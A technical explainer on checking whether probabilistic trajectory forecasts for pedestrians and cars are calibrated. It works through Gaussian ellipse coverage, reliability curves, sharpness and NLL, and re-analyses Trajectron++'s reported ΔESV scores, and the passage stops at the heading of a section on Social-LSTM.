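# Calibration of Trajectory Forecasts: Do 95 Percent Regions Contain the True Path?

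## What a 95 percent region claims and how the claim is checked

A trajectory forecast predicts where a moving object, such as a pedestrian, car, hurricane or satellite, will be at a series of future moments. A point forecast gives one position for each moment, while a probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over positions. That distribution can be used to draw a prediction region, an area that should contain the object with a stated probability, called the nominal level. Software that steers a robot or car among people uses these regions to decide where it can safely go. If its 95 percent regions contain the true position only 80 percent of the time, the vehicle will pass closer to people than its designers intended. If the regions are so large that they almost always contain the true position, the vehicle will make needless detours and stops.

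Coverage is the observed share of true positions that fall inside their predicted regions. A forecast is overconfident when coverage is below the nominal level and underconfident when coverage is above it. Coverage is measured by counting, and the result depends on how the regions were drawn, which cases are included and how many of them are independent.

Much of the research on pedestrians uses the ETH/UCY recordings, in which fixed, elevated cameras filmed people walking outside a hotel, on a university campus and in other public places. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a model receives eight positions of one person, recorded 0.4 seconds apart, and forecasts the next twelve. The input covers 3.2 seconds and the forecast covers 4.8 seconds, during which someone walking at 1.3 metres per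 second travels about six metres. The horizon is how far into the future a forecast position lies, so it is 0.4 seconds at step 1 and 4.8 seconds at step 12.

Researchers commonly train on all locations but one and test on the one left out. Cheraghi Pouria and her co-authors instead mostly trained on 70 percent of each dataset and tested on the rest, so that the training and test data would be similar. In *Reliable Probabilistic Human Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Applications*, Hetzel, Reichert and colleagues (2024) object to observing a pedestrian for 3.2 seconds before a car makes its first forecast, because the critical moment has usually passed by then.

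### The Gaussian forecast and its ellipse

Many models forecast each step as a two-dimensional Gaussian, or normal distribution, specified by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The mean is the most probable position. The covariance matrix gives the spread in each direction and the degree to which the two coordinates vary together. Points of equal probability density form an ellipse around the mean. *Geometric Insights into the Multivariate Gaussian Distribution* points out that this ellipse is the smallest region that holds a given probability.

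To find out whether a true position x lies inside the ellipse, one computes its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is distance measured in units of the predicted spread. If the ellipse lines up with the direction of walking, the formula reduces to (error along the path ÷ predicted standard deviation along it)² plus (error across the path ÷ predicted standard deviation across it)². Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre along the path and 0.4 metres across it at step 12. A pedestrian who is 2 metres ahead of the predicted point and 0.4 metres to the left has d² = 4 + 1 = 5. A pedestrian who is 1.5 metres ahead and 0.8 metres to the left has a larger d², 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, despite being nearer to the predicted point (1.7 metres away against 2.04).

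The 95 percent region needs a threshold for d². Wang, Shi and Miao (2015), in *Confidence Analysis of Standard Deviational Ellipse*, derive it with a change of coordinates. Dividing each axis of the ellipse by its standard deviation turns the forecast into a round Gaussian with a spread of 1 in every direction, and the ellipse into a circle of radius r. A thin ring at radius ρ has circumference 2πρ, and the density there is e^(−ρ²/2) ÷ 2π. Adding up the rings from 0 to r gives

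P(d² ≤ r²) = ∫₀ʳ ρ e^(−ρ²/2) dρ = 1 − e^(−r²/2)

Statisticians call this the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Setting the probability to 0.95 gives r² = −2 ln 0.05 = 5.99, so in the example above, the pedestrian with d² = 5 is inside the 95 percent region and the one with d² = 6.25 is outside. The ellipse reaches √5.99 = 2.45 standard deviations along each axis, compared with 1.96 for a 95 percent interval on a single coordinate.

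The same formula gives the probability inside the one-, two- and three-sigma ellipses, whose half-axes are one, two and three standard deviations long.

| Size of region | One dimension (interval) | Two dimensions (ellipse) |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 68.27% | 39.35% |
| 2σ | 95.45% | 86.47% |
| 3σ | 99.73% | 98.89% |

The percentages drop because a point in the plane has to be close to the mean in both coordinates. The square in which each coordinate lies within one standard deviation of the mean holds only 0.68 × 0.68, or about 47 percent, of the probability, and the ellipse holds less because it leaves out the square's corners.

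Mixing up the two columns is an old mistake. Wang and colleagues found it in the help pages of ArcGIS 10.1, a widely used mapping program, which gave 68, 95 and 99 percent for one-, two- and three-sigma ellipses. The current ArcGIS Pro help page, *How Directional Distribution (Standard Deviational Ellipse) works*, warns that the one-dimensional percentages do not hold for two-dimensional data. Someone who tests coverage with two-sigma ellipses, expects 95 percent and finds 86 percent will wrongly conclude that a perfectly calibrated forecast is overconfident. Cheraghi Pouria and her co-authors use the correct values, 0.39, 0.86 and 0.99, in their score ΔESV, which is observed coverage minus ideal coverage.

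### What a misjudged spread does to coverage

Suppose the model gets the mean and the shape of the ellipse right but predicts a standard deviation c times the true one. Every squared distance it computes is then the correct squared distance divided by c². A true position counts as inside when the correct d² is at most 5.99c², and the probability of that is

coverage = 1 − e^(−5.99c²/2) = 1 − 0.05^(c²)

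With c = 0.5, the exponent is 0.25. Since 0.05^0.25 ≈ 0.47, the 95 percent region covers about 53 percent. For any other nominal level p, 1 − p replaces 0.05.

| Predicted ÷ true standard deviation (c) | Area of region compared with the correct one | Coverage of 95% region | Coverage of 50% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 52.7% | 15.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 85.3% | 35.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 91.2% | 43.0% |
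| 1 | 1 | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 99.1% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 99.9% | 79.0% |

In the 95 percent column, coverage falls quickly when regions are too small but rises by only five points when they have more than twice the proper area, because coverage cannot exceed 100 percent. Underconfidence is much easier to see at the 50 percent level, where regions oversized by the same factor have 79 percent coverage.

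The formula also gives c from an observed coverage. If a nominal 95 percent region covers 90 percent of outcomes, then c = 0.88, meaning the standard deviations are about 12 percent too small, provided the spread is the only fault. A model with the right spread whose mean is always off by one standard deviation covers about 87 percent, the same as a perfectly centred model with c = 0.82. Errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian also change these figures. Low coverage therefore proves that something is wrong with the forecast, but it is not enough to identify the fault.

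### Counting, and the reliability curve

Suppose ten pedestrians each have one forecast for step 12, and their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6, 2.4, 3.1, 4.4, 5.2, 7.3 and 9.8. Eight of the ten are at most 5.99, so the 95 percent regions contain 80 percent of the true positions. The same forecasts can be used to test any other level p by replacing 5.99 with −2 ln(1 − p).

| Nominal level | Threshold for d² | Inside | Coverage |
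|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 80% | 3.22 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 90% | 4.61 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 95% | 5.99 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

A reliability curve plots these pairs, with the nominal level on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its curve follows the diagonal from lower left to upper right. Here the curve starts at zero, rises more slowly than the diagonal, runs 20 points below it through the middle and then climbs steeply to 100 percent. A curve below the diagonal means overconfidence and one above it underconfidence, as *UQ-Loc* (2026), a paper on locating vehicles with laser scanners, explains for its three-dimensional forecasts. A curve can also cross the diagonal, for example when a model's regions are too large at 50 percent and too small at 95, typically because it makes many small errors and a few very large ones.

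The average of d² is a useful check alongside the curve. For a correct two-dimensional Gaussian it is 2, one for each dimension. The ten values of d² here average 3.54, which suggests c = √(2 ÷ 3.54), or about 0.75. With that value, the formula for a misjudged spread predicts coverage of 32, 60, 73 and 82 percent at the four levels, very close to the counts. In this invented case, a spread that is a quarter too small would account for the whole curve.

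Authors often summarize the curve with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the absolute gaps between coverage and nominal level. Because the gaps are absolute, ECE does not show whether the regions were too small or too large.

The count also works for non-Gaussian forecasts, as long as the model supplies a density. Hetzel and colleagues forecast each step as a mixture of three Gaussians, whose regions need not be ellipses. They draw random points from the forecast and find the share whose density is at least as high as the density at the true position. If that share is 0.95 or less, the true position lies inside the 95 percent region. For a single Gaussian, the 95 percent region has 2.6 times the area of the 68 percent region, whatever the spread. For the mixture forecasts, on four collections of road-traffic recordings, the average area of the 95 percent regions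 was nearly five times that of the 68 percent regions, so a threshold of 5.99 would have been wrong.

Readers of published figures should also check whether a score describes the model's original forecast or an adjusted one. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses the chi-squared threshold given above and computes ECE from the model's original covariance. Its 95 percent coverage comes from regions that conformal prediction has already resized using errors on held-out data. Both procedures are legitimate, but the ECE does not measure the calibration of the resized regions.

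### Per-step, whole-path and conditional coverage

The pedestrian's forecast consists of twelve regions, one for each step, so "the 95 percent regions contain the true path" can mean two things. Per-step coverage is the share of pedestrians who were inside the region at a given step, calculated separately for each step. Whole-path coverage is the share who were inside the region at all twelve steps. A pedestrian who is outside the region only at step 9 counts as a hit in eleven of the per-step figures but as a miss for the whole path.

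Whole-path coverage cannot exceed the lowest per-step coverage. Suppose a path has 12 steps and the region at each step covers exactly 95 percent of pedestrians. Whole-path coverage would be 95 percent if the same 5 percent of pedestrians were outside at every step, and 54 percent (0.95¹²) if misses at different steps were independent. It would be lowest, at 40 percent (100 minus 12 times 5), if no pedestrian were outside more than once. Forecast errors for pedestrians build up over time, so someone outside at step 9 is probably still outside at step 10, and real coverage should be well above that minimum of 40 percent.

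In radio channel forecasting, for example, *TRACE-CRC* (2026) predicts the channel's state several steps ahead, with a target of 90 percent coverage. Regions built separately for each step contained the complete sequence in only 71 percent of cases. Building them separately explains only part of that shortfall, because their per-step coverage was itself mostly below 90 percent.

Averaging coverage over all the steps hides how it changes with the horizon. If coverage falls evenly from 99 percent at step 1 to 91 percent at step 12, the average is still 95 percent. Hetzel and his co-authors avoid this by plotting separate reliability curves for horizons from 0.8 to 4.8 seconds.

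Conditional coverage is coverage within a particular kind of situation. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pedestrians walk straight on and 100 turn. If the regions contain the paths of 882 who walk straight and 68 who turn, overall coverage is 95 percent, but it is 98 percent for people walking straight and 68 percent for people turning. A vehicle needs the forecast most when someone turns. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes the same point with two groups and adds that equal coverage in both is not enough, because conditional coverage strictly requires the stated probability to hold for every input. No method can guarantee that without strong assumptions about the data.

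In practice, researchers sort cases into groups and compute coverage in each. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, warn that this requires many cases per group and that the result depends heavily on how the cases are grouped. With 25 cases in a group, the observed coverage of a perfectly calibrated 95 percent region will differ from 95 percent by an average of 3.5 percentage points by chance. Averaging the absolute gaps over many small groups therefore makes a calibrated region look miscalibrated.

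Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict, from the features of each situation, whether the true outcome will fall inside the region. If conditional coverage holds, no classifier can do better than predicting a 95 percent chance every time. If one does better on cases left out of its training, coverage differs from 95 percent in some situations. Failure to do better is weaker evidence that coverage holds, because a stronger classifier might have succeeded. Apart from sampling noise, the score can therefore understate the problem but not exaggerate it.

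### How precise a coverage figure is

Measured coverage is a proportion from a finite sample, so with n independent cases and true coverage p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For 1,000 cases at 95 percent, this is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points. A calibrated model would score between roughly 93.6 and 96.4 percent in most such tests. A result of 90 percent, seven standard errors below 95, is evidence of overconfidence, but a result of 94 percent is not. With only 100 cases, such as the turning pedestrians above, the standard error is 2.2 points.

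The formula assumes independent cases, but the cases in trajectory datasets are rarely independent. Researchers usually slide a window along each recorded track and treat every position of the window as a new case. *Snapshot* (2024), a study of pedestrians in urban traffic, describes a window of 70 time steps that moves forward five steps at a time, so two neighbouring samples share 65 of their 70 steps. This reuse is understandable, because the original validation set had only 1,572 pedestrian tracks. But if a person stops abruptly to answer the phone, the forecasts for all the windows that contain the stop are likely to miss together, so a single event can be counted as a dozen failures.

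Even with an ideal model, the results of forecasts made k steps ahead can be dependent when they are up to k − 1 steps apart, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) note in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. For step 12 of a pedestrian forecast, that is up to eleven steps, or 4.4 seconds. A model that is not ideal can err on the same person for much longer, for instance if that person walks unusually fast throughout the recording.

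If each person contributes m windows and the hits and misses of one person have correlation ρ, the variance of the coverage estimate is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the windows were independent. For 1,000 windows from 100 people, ten each, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, as if there were only about 180 independent windows. The twelve steps of one forecast are not independent either, so 1,000 forecasts do not amount to 12,000 independent trials. Resampling whole people or whole scenes, instead of individual windows, and recomputing coverage each time gives a more realistic error estimate.

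### Sharpness

A forecast can have correct coverage and still be useless. For example, a model could ignore the pedestrian's first eight positions and always draw the area in which 95 percent of all pedestrians end up. Sharpness describes how small the regions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues state the aim as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, which means that the best forecast is the one with the smallest regions among those with correct coverage.

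They demonstrate the need for both measures in a simulation with 10,000 rounds. In each round, a random number with variance 1 represents the current state of the weather, and the outcome is that number plus random noise, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the current state and issues a distribution centered on it with variance 1. A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run average and issues the same distribution every time, with variance 2. Their 90 percent intervals covered 90.0 and 90.7 percent of outcomes respectively, so the two forecasters are indistinguishable by coverage. The ideal forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29. The climatological forecaster's averaged 4.65, which is 41 percent wider, because that forecaster did not know the current state.

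A small region is useful only if it contains the true path about as often as claimed. *ELLIPSE* (2026) predicts waypoints, the points a planned route should pass through, with ellipses meant to contain the true waypoint 90 percent of the time. The version calibrated only on clean demonstrations had the smallest ellipses and the worst coverage. Calibrating it on more varied data improved coverage considerably, but only by making the ellipses much larger. *Effective Confidence Region Prediction Using Probability Forecasters* (Lindsay and Lindsay, 2024) reports the same trade-off in medical diagnosis, where a region is a list of possible diseases. One algorithm's 95 percent lists averaged 1.4 of nine diseases and omitted the true one in 18 percent of cases. Another algorithm's lists averaged 2.1 diseases and came far closer to the promised 5 percent error rate. Lindsay and Lindsay preferred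 the longer lists because, they argued, a region loses its meaning if its stated confidence level is false.

For a Gaussian trajectory forecast, the natural measure of sharpness is the area of the 95 percent ellipse, which equals π × 5.99 × the product of the standard deviations along its two axes. The region in the walking example, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.4 metres, has an area of 7.5 square metres. Halving both standard deviations would reduce the area to 1.9 square metres, but this would improve the forecast only if the true errors had also halved.

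### Displacement error and negative log-likelihood

Most papers on trajectory forecasting rank models by other scores. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in metres between the predicted and true positions over all steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the true position, so lower is better.

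ADE and FDE use the predicted mean and ignore the covariance. Suppose two models predict identical means, but one has correct ellipses and the other halves every standard deviation. Their displacement errors are identical, but their 95 percent regions contain the true position 95 and 53 percent of the time, respectively. For models that output many possible paths, authors often report the error of only the best path, commonly out of 20, which also doesn't measure how often a region would contain the truth.

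For a Gaussian forecast, NLL equals ln(2π√det Σ) + d²/2, where the first term grows with the area of the ellipse and the second shrinks as the ellipse gets larger. On average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution. But NLL combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so a gain in accuracy can hide a loss of calibration. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction and the model predicts exactly that, its average NLL is 2.84 and its 95 percent regions contain the true position 95 percent of the time. A second model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres but which predicts 0.35, has a lower, and therefore better, average NLL of 1.78, although its 95 percent regions contain the true position only 77 percent of the time.

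Results on the ETH/UCY recordings show that a model with lower displacement error can have coverage further from the nominal level. Hetzel and colleagues added a reliability test to the code of four published models and compared them with their own model. MID had the lowest average displacement error, 0.21 metres for the best of 20 paths, against 0.26 for theirs. The average gap between coverage and nominal level was about 15 percentage points for MID and 9 for theirs. They ask for an average gap of at most 5 points, which none of the five models achieved.

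## Trajectron++: coverage of pedestrian and car forecasts as the horizon grows

Trajectron++ (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) is a neural network that forecasts the movements of pedestrians and vehicles. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021; presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2022), Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues counted how often the model's regions contained the true position at several horizons. Their figures describe a 2020 model, not current ones, but they quantify overconfidence at each horizon for both pedestrians and cars.

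Trajectron++ condenses the past movements of an object and its neighbours into a list of numbers, then assigns probabilities to 25 kinds of behaviour learned during training. For each kind, it forecasts the object's controls, such as a car's acceleration and steering rate, step by step as a Gaussian. A simple physical model turns the controls into positions, and the forecast for each moment is a mixture of up to 25 Gaussians, each with its own mean, ellipse and weight.

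The covariance of each Gaussian grows by the rule

Σₜ₊₁ = F Σₜ Fᵀ + G Σᵤ Gᵀ

where F carries the existing uncertainty forward by one step, Σᵤ is the uncertainty about the controls, and G converts it into uncertainty about the object's position, heading and speed. The controls are the only source of uncertainty, which means that the model treats the object's present position and speed as exactly known.

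### The score ΔESV

Ivanovic and his co-authors measured calibration with ΔESV (Delta Empirical Sigma Value), the observed coverage of the one-, two- or three-sigma region minus the ideal coverage of 0.39, 0.86 or 0.99. A negative value indicates overconfidence. For example, if 57 percent of true positions fall inside the two-sigma region, ΔESV₂ is 0.57 − 0.86 = −0.29.

The range of possible scores depends on the level. ΔESV₁ cannot fall below −0.39, so a score of −0.31 is close to the worst possible result. ΔESV₃ cannot rise above 0.01 but can fall much lower, and a score of −0.31 would still leave two thirds of the true positions inside the region. The scores are easier to read when converted back into coverage.

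Two versions of the paper give different scores, so converting them to coverage requires care. For pedestrians at 4.8 seconds, Ivanovic and colleagues first reported −0.60, −0.68 and −0.49 at the three levels. The later version of *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) gives −0.31, −0.59 and −0.48. The scores differ by 0.29, 0.09 and 0.01, which matches the gaps between the one-dimensional and two-dimensional percentages. The first version's table evidently compared two-dimensional ellipses with the percentages for one-dimensional intervals, although the text beside it gave the correct values. With the matching reference percentages, both versions give coverage of 8, 27 and 51 percent. Combining the old score of −0.68 with the correct 86 percent would give 18 percent instead of 27.

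### Coverage of pedestrians and cars

For pedestrians, the researchers left each of the five ETH/UCY datasets out of training in turn and averaged the results. For cars, they used nuScenes, which contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and annotated twice a second. In the first car test, the inputs were human annotations that the researchers passed through a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from successive measurements. The table gives Trajectron++'s coverage, calculated from the later version's scores.

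| Data | Horizon | 1σ region (ideal 39%) | 2σ region (ideal 86%) | 3σ region (ideal 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1.2 s | 11% | 57% | 75% |
| Pedestrians | 2.4 s | 9% | 39% | 60% |
| Pedestrians | 3.6 s | 8% | 32% | 55% |
| Pedestrians | 4.8 s | 8% | 27% | 51% |
| Cars, annotated inputs | 1 s | 20% | 38% | 46% |
| Cars, annotated inputs | 2 s | 24% | 41% | 49% |
| Cars, annotated inputs | 3 s | 27% | 45% | 53% |
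| Cars, detector and tracker | 1 s | 4% | 13% | 18% |
| Cars, detector and tracker | 2 s | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| Cars, detector and tracker | 3 s | 4% | 15% | 21% |

For pedestrians, the two-sigma region loses more than half its coverage between 1.2 and 4.8 seconds, and most of that loss, 18 points, occurs by 2.4 seconds. The one-sigma scores hardly change, but only because they are already near their lower limit. At 4.8 seconds, coverage at all three levels is consistent with standard deviations about 0.4 times what they should be. At that ratio, a 95 percent region would contain the true position about 38 percent of the time. The shortfall is too large to be due to chance, because the recordings contain 1,536 pedestrians, and even one forecast from each would give a standard error of about one point for a coverage of 27 percent.

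Coverage of cars, unlike that of pedestrians, improves slightly as the horizon grows. The three-sigma region should miss about one car in a hundred, but it misses more than half of them at 1 second and slightly fewer at 3 seconds. Ivanovic and colleagues describe the first few ellipses as almost invisible and the later ones as spreading over several lanes, sometimes several roads. Overconfidence therefore does not always get worse with the horizon, and testing only the last step would have missed the worst result for cars.

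The last three rows come from a more realistic test, in which the CenterPoint detector found the cars in raw laser scans and the AB3DMOT tracker linked the detections into tracks. The researchers still compared the forecasts with the annotated future positions. Three-sigma coverage dropped to between 18 and 21 percent, and the average error at 3 seconds rose from 2.34 to 3.66 metres. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* gives a reason to expect such a drop: in the usual datasets, human labellers refine both the inputs and the true paths, often with methods that are too slow for a moving car or need data from the future.

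### Why coverage changes with the horizon

Coverage can fall as the horizon grows if a model treats a lasting error as a series of unrelated ones. Suppose a model misestimates each pedestrian's velocity by an amount that stays constant throughout the forecast, so the position error grows by the same amount at every step. If that amount has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in each direction across pedestrians, the error after k steps has a standard deviation of 0.1k metres in each direction.

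The model knows the figure of 0.1 metres but assumes that each step brings a new, independent error. Independent errors partly cancel. Their variances add up, and the predicted standard deviation is only 0.1√k metres. The ratio of predicted to true standard deviation is then c = 1/√k, and the formula for a misjudged spread, coverage = 1 − 0.05^(c²), becomes

coverage of the 95 percent region = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

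| Step k | Predicted standard deviation | True standard deviation | Coverage of 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 95% |
| 2 | 0.14 m | 0.20 m | 78% |
| 6 | 0.24 m | 0.60 m | 39% |
| 12 | 0.35 m | 1.20 m | 22% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at step 1. Its 95 percent region grows at every step, but the errors grow faster, so coverage falls to 22 percent.

The covariance rule of Trajectron++ adds uncertainty in the same way. If the control is the walking velocity, F leaves the existing covariance unchanged and each step adds a new contribution. The model need not show the decay in the table, since the network forecasts Σᵤ separately for each step and could learn to increase it. To keep up with a constant velocity error, it would have to add 23 times as much variance at step 12 as at step 1 (12² − 11² = 23).

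Real errors lie between constant and independent. If the errors of any two steps have correlation ρ, then c² = 1 ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the two-sigma region would cover 63, 44, 33 and 26 percent at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12, compared with the 57, 39, 32 and 27 percent measured for Trajectron++. This close match makes the mechanism plausible, but other causes could produce a similar curve.

Coverage can fall as the horizon grows because pedestrians change their intentions. Nayak, Eskandarian and Doerzaph (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation of pedestrian future trajectory using Bayesian approximation*, point out that people tend to change direction swiftly and that single-path forecasts drift away from the truth over long horizons. Suppose a model's 95 percent regions have the right coverage for pedestrians who carry on as before, but at each step 2 percent of those remaining do something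 unexpected and leave the region for good. Coverage at step k is then 0.95 × 0.98ᵏ, which is 89 percent at step 3 and 75 percent at step 12. A mixture forecast can allow for a turn by giving it a separate component, and fails only if that component is missing or has too little weight.

Noise in the input can have the opposite effect, making coverage rise with the horizon. Suppose the tracker's estimate of a car's starting position has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each direction, and the model ignores this error. The model predicts a spread of 0.2 metres at 1 second and 0.9 metres at 3 seconds, and both would be correct if the starting position were exact. The true variance at 1 second is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, so c² = 0.04 ÷ 0.13 = 0.31 and the 95 percent region covers 60 percent. At 3 seconds the ignored error is small compared with the predicted spread, and coverage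 is 93 percent.

The cars show this pattern, with their lowest coverage at 1 second, and it is consistent with the almost invisible first ellipses. An ignored error in the starting speed would produce a different pattern, because its effect on position grows with time. Ignored noise can therefore reduce coverage at any horizon, depending on which quantity the tracker got wrong.

### A loss that takes account of the tracker's uncertainty

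Many trackers already estimate their uncertainty, usually as a covariance matrix, but forecasting models have traditionally used only the most likely position and speed. Ivanovic and his co-authors gave Trajectron++ the tracker's covariances as additional input and added a term to its training loss.

They argue that the extra input was not enough by itself because training on log-probability still rewards shrinking the forecast ellipse onto where the object actually went. This is true for any single outcome known in advance. Researchers dispute whether such training makes forecasts overconfident in general, since the true distribution scores best on average over many uncertain outcomes.

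The additional term compares each forecast with a Gaussian centred on the true future position, whose covariance comes from the tracker. It uses the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For two round Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations s and t, the distance is

ln((s² + t²) ÷ 2st)

The Bhattacharyya distance is ln 1.25 = 0.22 when the forecast's standard deviation is half or double the target's. It rises to 1.62 when the forecast's standard deviation is a tenth of the target's, and it grows without limit as the forecast shrinks to a point. The researchers also tried the Hellinger distance, which often reached its maximum of 1 and could stall training, and a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gave similar values to the Bhattacharyya distance but took longer to compute.

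To separate the effects, they also trained a version on the distance term alone, without log-probability. The next table compares the three versions at each test's longest horizon. The error is the average distance between the predicted mean and the true position at that horizon.

| Test | Training | 1σ (ideal 39%) | 2σ (ideal 86%) | 3σ (ideal 99%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 4.8 s | Trajectron++ | 8% | 27% | 51% | 1.13 m |
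| | Distance term only | 85% | 97% | 99% | 1.13 m |
| | Both terms | 34% | 68% | 85% | 1.16 m |
| Cars, annotated inputs, 3 s | Trajectron++ | 27% | 45% | 53% | 2.34 m |
| | Distance term only | 77% | 95% | 99% | 2.28 m |
| | Both terms | 40% | 57% | 62% | 2.12 m |
| Cars, detector and tracker, 3 s | Trajectron++ | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| | Distance term only | 66% | 87% | 95% | 3.13 m |
| | Both terms | 36% | 55% | 67% | 3.09 m |

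For pedestrians, the combined method raised two-sigma coverage at 4.8 seconds from 27 to 68 percent, but it also increased the forecast error by 3 centimetres. Coverage still fell as the horizon grew. At 1.2 seconds, the two-sigma region covered 93 percent and the one-sigma region 75 percent, so the forecasts went from underconfident to overconfident within five seconds.

On cars with annotated inputs, the one-sigma region has 40 percent coverage, close to the ideal of 39. But the three-sigma region still misses 38 percent of cars, nine points fewer than with Trajectron++. The paper's conclusion that the new term "effectively addresses" overconfidence overstates these results.

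The version with only the distance term has much higher coverage, mostly because its regions are too large. At 1.2 seconds, almost every pedestrian was inside its one-sigma region, with an NLL of 1.58 and an average error of 12 centimetres. If the forecast was roughly one round Gaussian, these figures correspond to a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 metres, several times the typical error. With a real detector, however, this version did better than the combined method at both outer levels at 3 seconds, and its average error was only 4 centimetres larger. Ivanovic and his co-authors object that its forecasts veer out of their lanes and across sidewalks, and its NLL was much worse.

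The size of these regions depends on the training target. A tracker's covariance describes the uncertainty in an object's position at a given moment. A forecast's uncertainty also includes what the object might do between now and the forecast time. The researchers had to estimate the covariances for all three real-world datasets with their own filters, starting each filter from the identity matrix, which corresponds to a standard deviation of one unit in each coordinate. A model trained towards such a target can produce regions that are too large at 1 second and too small at 5 seconds.

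In a simulation of three interacting particles, the researchers set the uncertainty themselves and trained the combined method only with large input covariances. When they tested it with small ones, its regions shrank to match. This shows that the model used its new input, but not whether the smaller regions contain the right share of outcomes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) describes a more recent model that passes on the tracker's uncertainty without a separate distance term. It takes each past position as a Gaussian, with a mean, two standard deviations and a correlation. Its output is trained with NLL, and it is also trained to imitate a second model trained on clean tracks. The noise added to past positions during training is correlated over time. This matters for the worked example because a model trained only on independent errors can't learn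 how fast lasting errors accumulate.

### Which region of the mixture was measured?

Trajectron++ outputs a mixture of up to 25 Gaussians, while ΔESV compares coverage with the percentages for a single Gaussian. A mixture has no standard deviation that would define a one-sigma ellipse. Ivanovic and his co-authors refer to the "i-sigma level set" of the predicted distribution but do not explain how they computed it for a mixture.

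ΔESV comes from *CovarianceNet* by Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer (2021), who explain how they evaluated Trajectron++. At each step, they kept only the Gaussian with the highest weight and counted how often the true position lay inside its ellipse. On the ETH data, average coverage was 50 percent at one sigma and 56 percent at three sigma. The one-sigma average is fairly close to the ideal 39 percent, but coverage had a spread of 32 points and was much too high at the first steps and much too low at the last.

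Scoring only one component can make a perfect forecast look overconfident. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the forecast has two correct, well-separated Gaussians, one on each side. The two-sigma ellipse of either component would contain the true position in 0.5 × 86 = 43 percent of cases, giving a ΔESV₂ of −0.43. At the first step, before the two paths separate, that component's ellipse would contain the true position in about 86 percent of cases, so measured coverage would fall as the horizon grows.

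The published figures are compatible with this effect. For cars at 1 second with annotated inputs, coverage is 52, 44 and 46 percent of the ideal at the three levels, which is roughly what one ellipse would produce if it were correct for half the cars and far from the other half. Those misses could be real, or the cars could have been inside other components that were not counted.

For pedestrians at 4.8 seconds, coverage at the three levels instead fits a single Gaussian with 0.4 times the proper spread. Many narrow, overlapping components would give the same result if only the central one were counted. Ivanovic and his co-authors saw several components with roughly equal positions and weights, and suggest that the model expresses its uncertainty through the weights while keeping each Gaussian narrow.

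NLL offers a partial check because it is computed under the full predicted distribution rather than one ellipse. If a single Gaussian has c times the correct standard deviation, its average NLL is higher than the correct Gaussian's by ln c² + 1/c² − 1, which is 3.4 for c = 0.4. The combined method's two-sigma coverage at 4.8 seconds implies c = 0.76 and an excess of only 0.2. If both forecasts were single Gaussians with similar means, the remedy should have lowered NLL by about 3.2. Instead, NLL rose slightly, from −0.54 to −0.27.

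Part of this discrepancy may come from the combined method using regions that are too large for people who are easy to predict, which also raises NLL. But an NLL gap of more than 3 is hard to explain if Trajectron++ is as overconfident as its ΔESV suggests. The full mixture probably covered more than 27 percent of pedestrians within its equivalent of the two-sigma region.

The same doubt applies to the measured benefit of the remedy. The distance term compares each component separately with the same target and averages the results by weight. A component on the left is therefore penalized whenever the pedestrian goes right, even if left and right were equally likely. This pushes the components together, and the version trained only on this term produced forecasts with a single peak. If ΔESV was computed from only the most probable component, some of its improvement could come from moving probability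 into that component.

In the simulation, Trajectron++ had 3 percent of the true positions inside its one-sigma region at 0.2 seconds and 90 percent inside its two-sigma region. If the ellipses were merely too small, a one-sigma region containing 3 percent would imply a two-sigma region containing about 13 percent. The reported figures imply that nearly nine in ten true positions lay between the two ellipses. That could happen if the predicted mean was always off by about the same amount, but a different kind of level set or a wrong table entry could also explain the figures.

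Coverage of the most probable Gaussian's ellipse is the right measure for a vehicle that plans around that Gaussian alone, and it was poor in the test by Postnikov and colleagues. If the vehicle uses all 25 Gaussians, coverage has to be measured over the whole mixture, as in the density test by Hetzel and colleagues.

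## Social-LSTM and its relatives: how the training loss changes coverage

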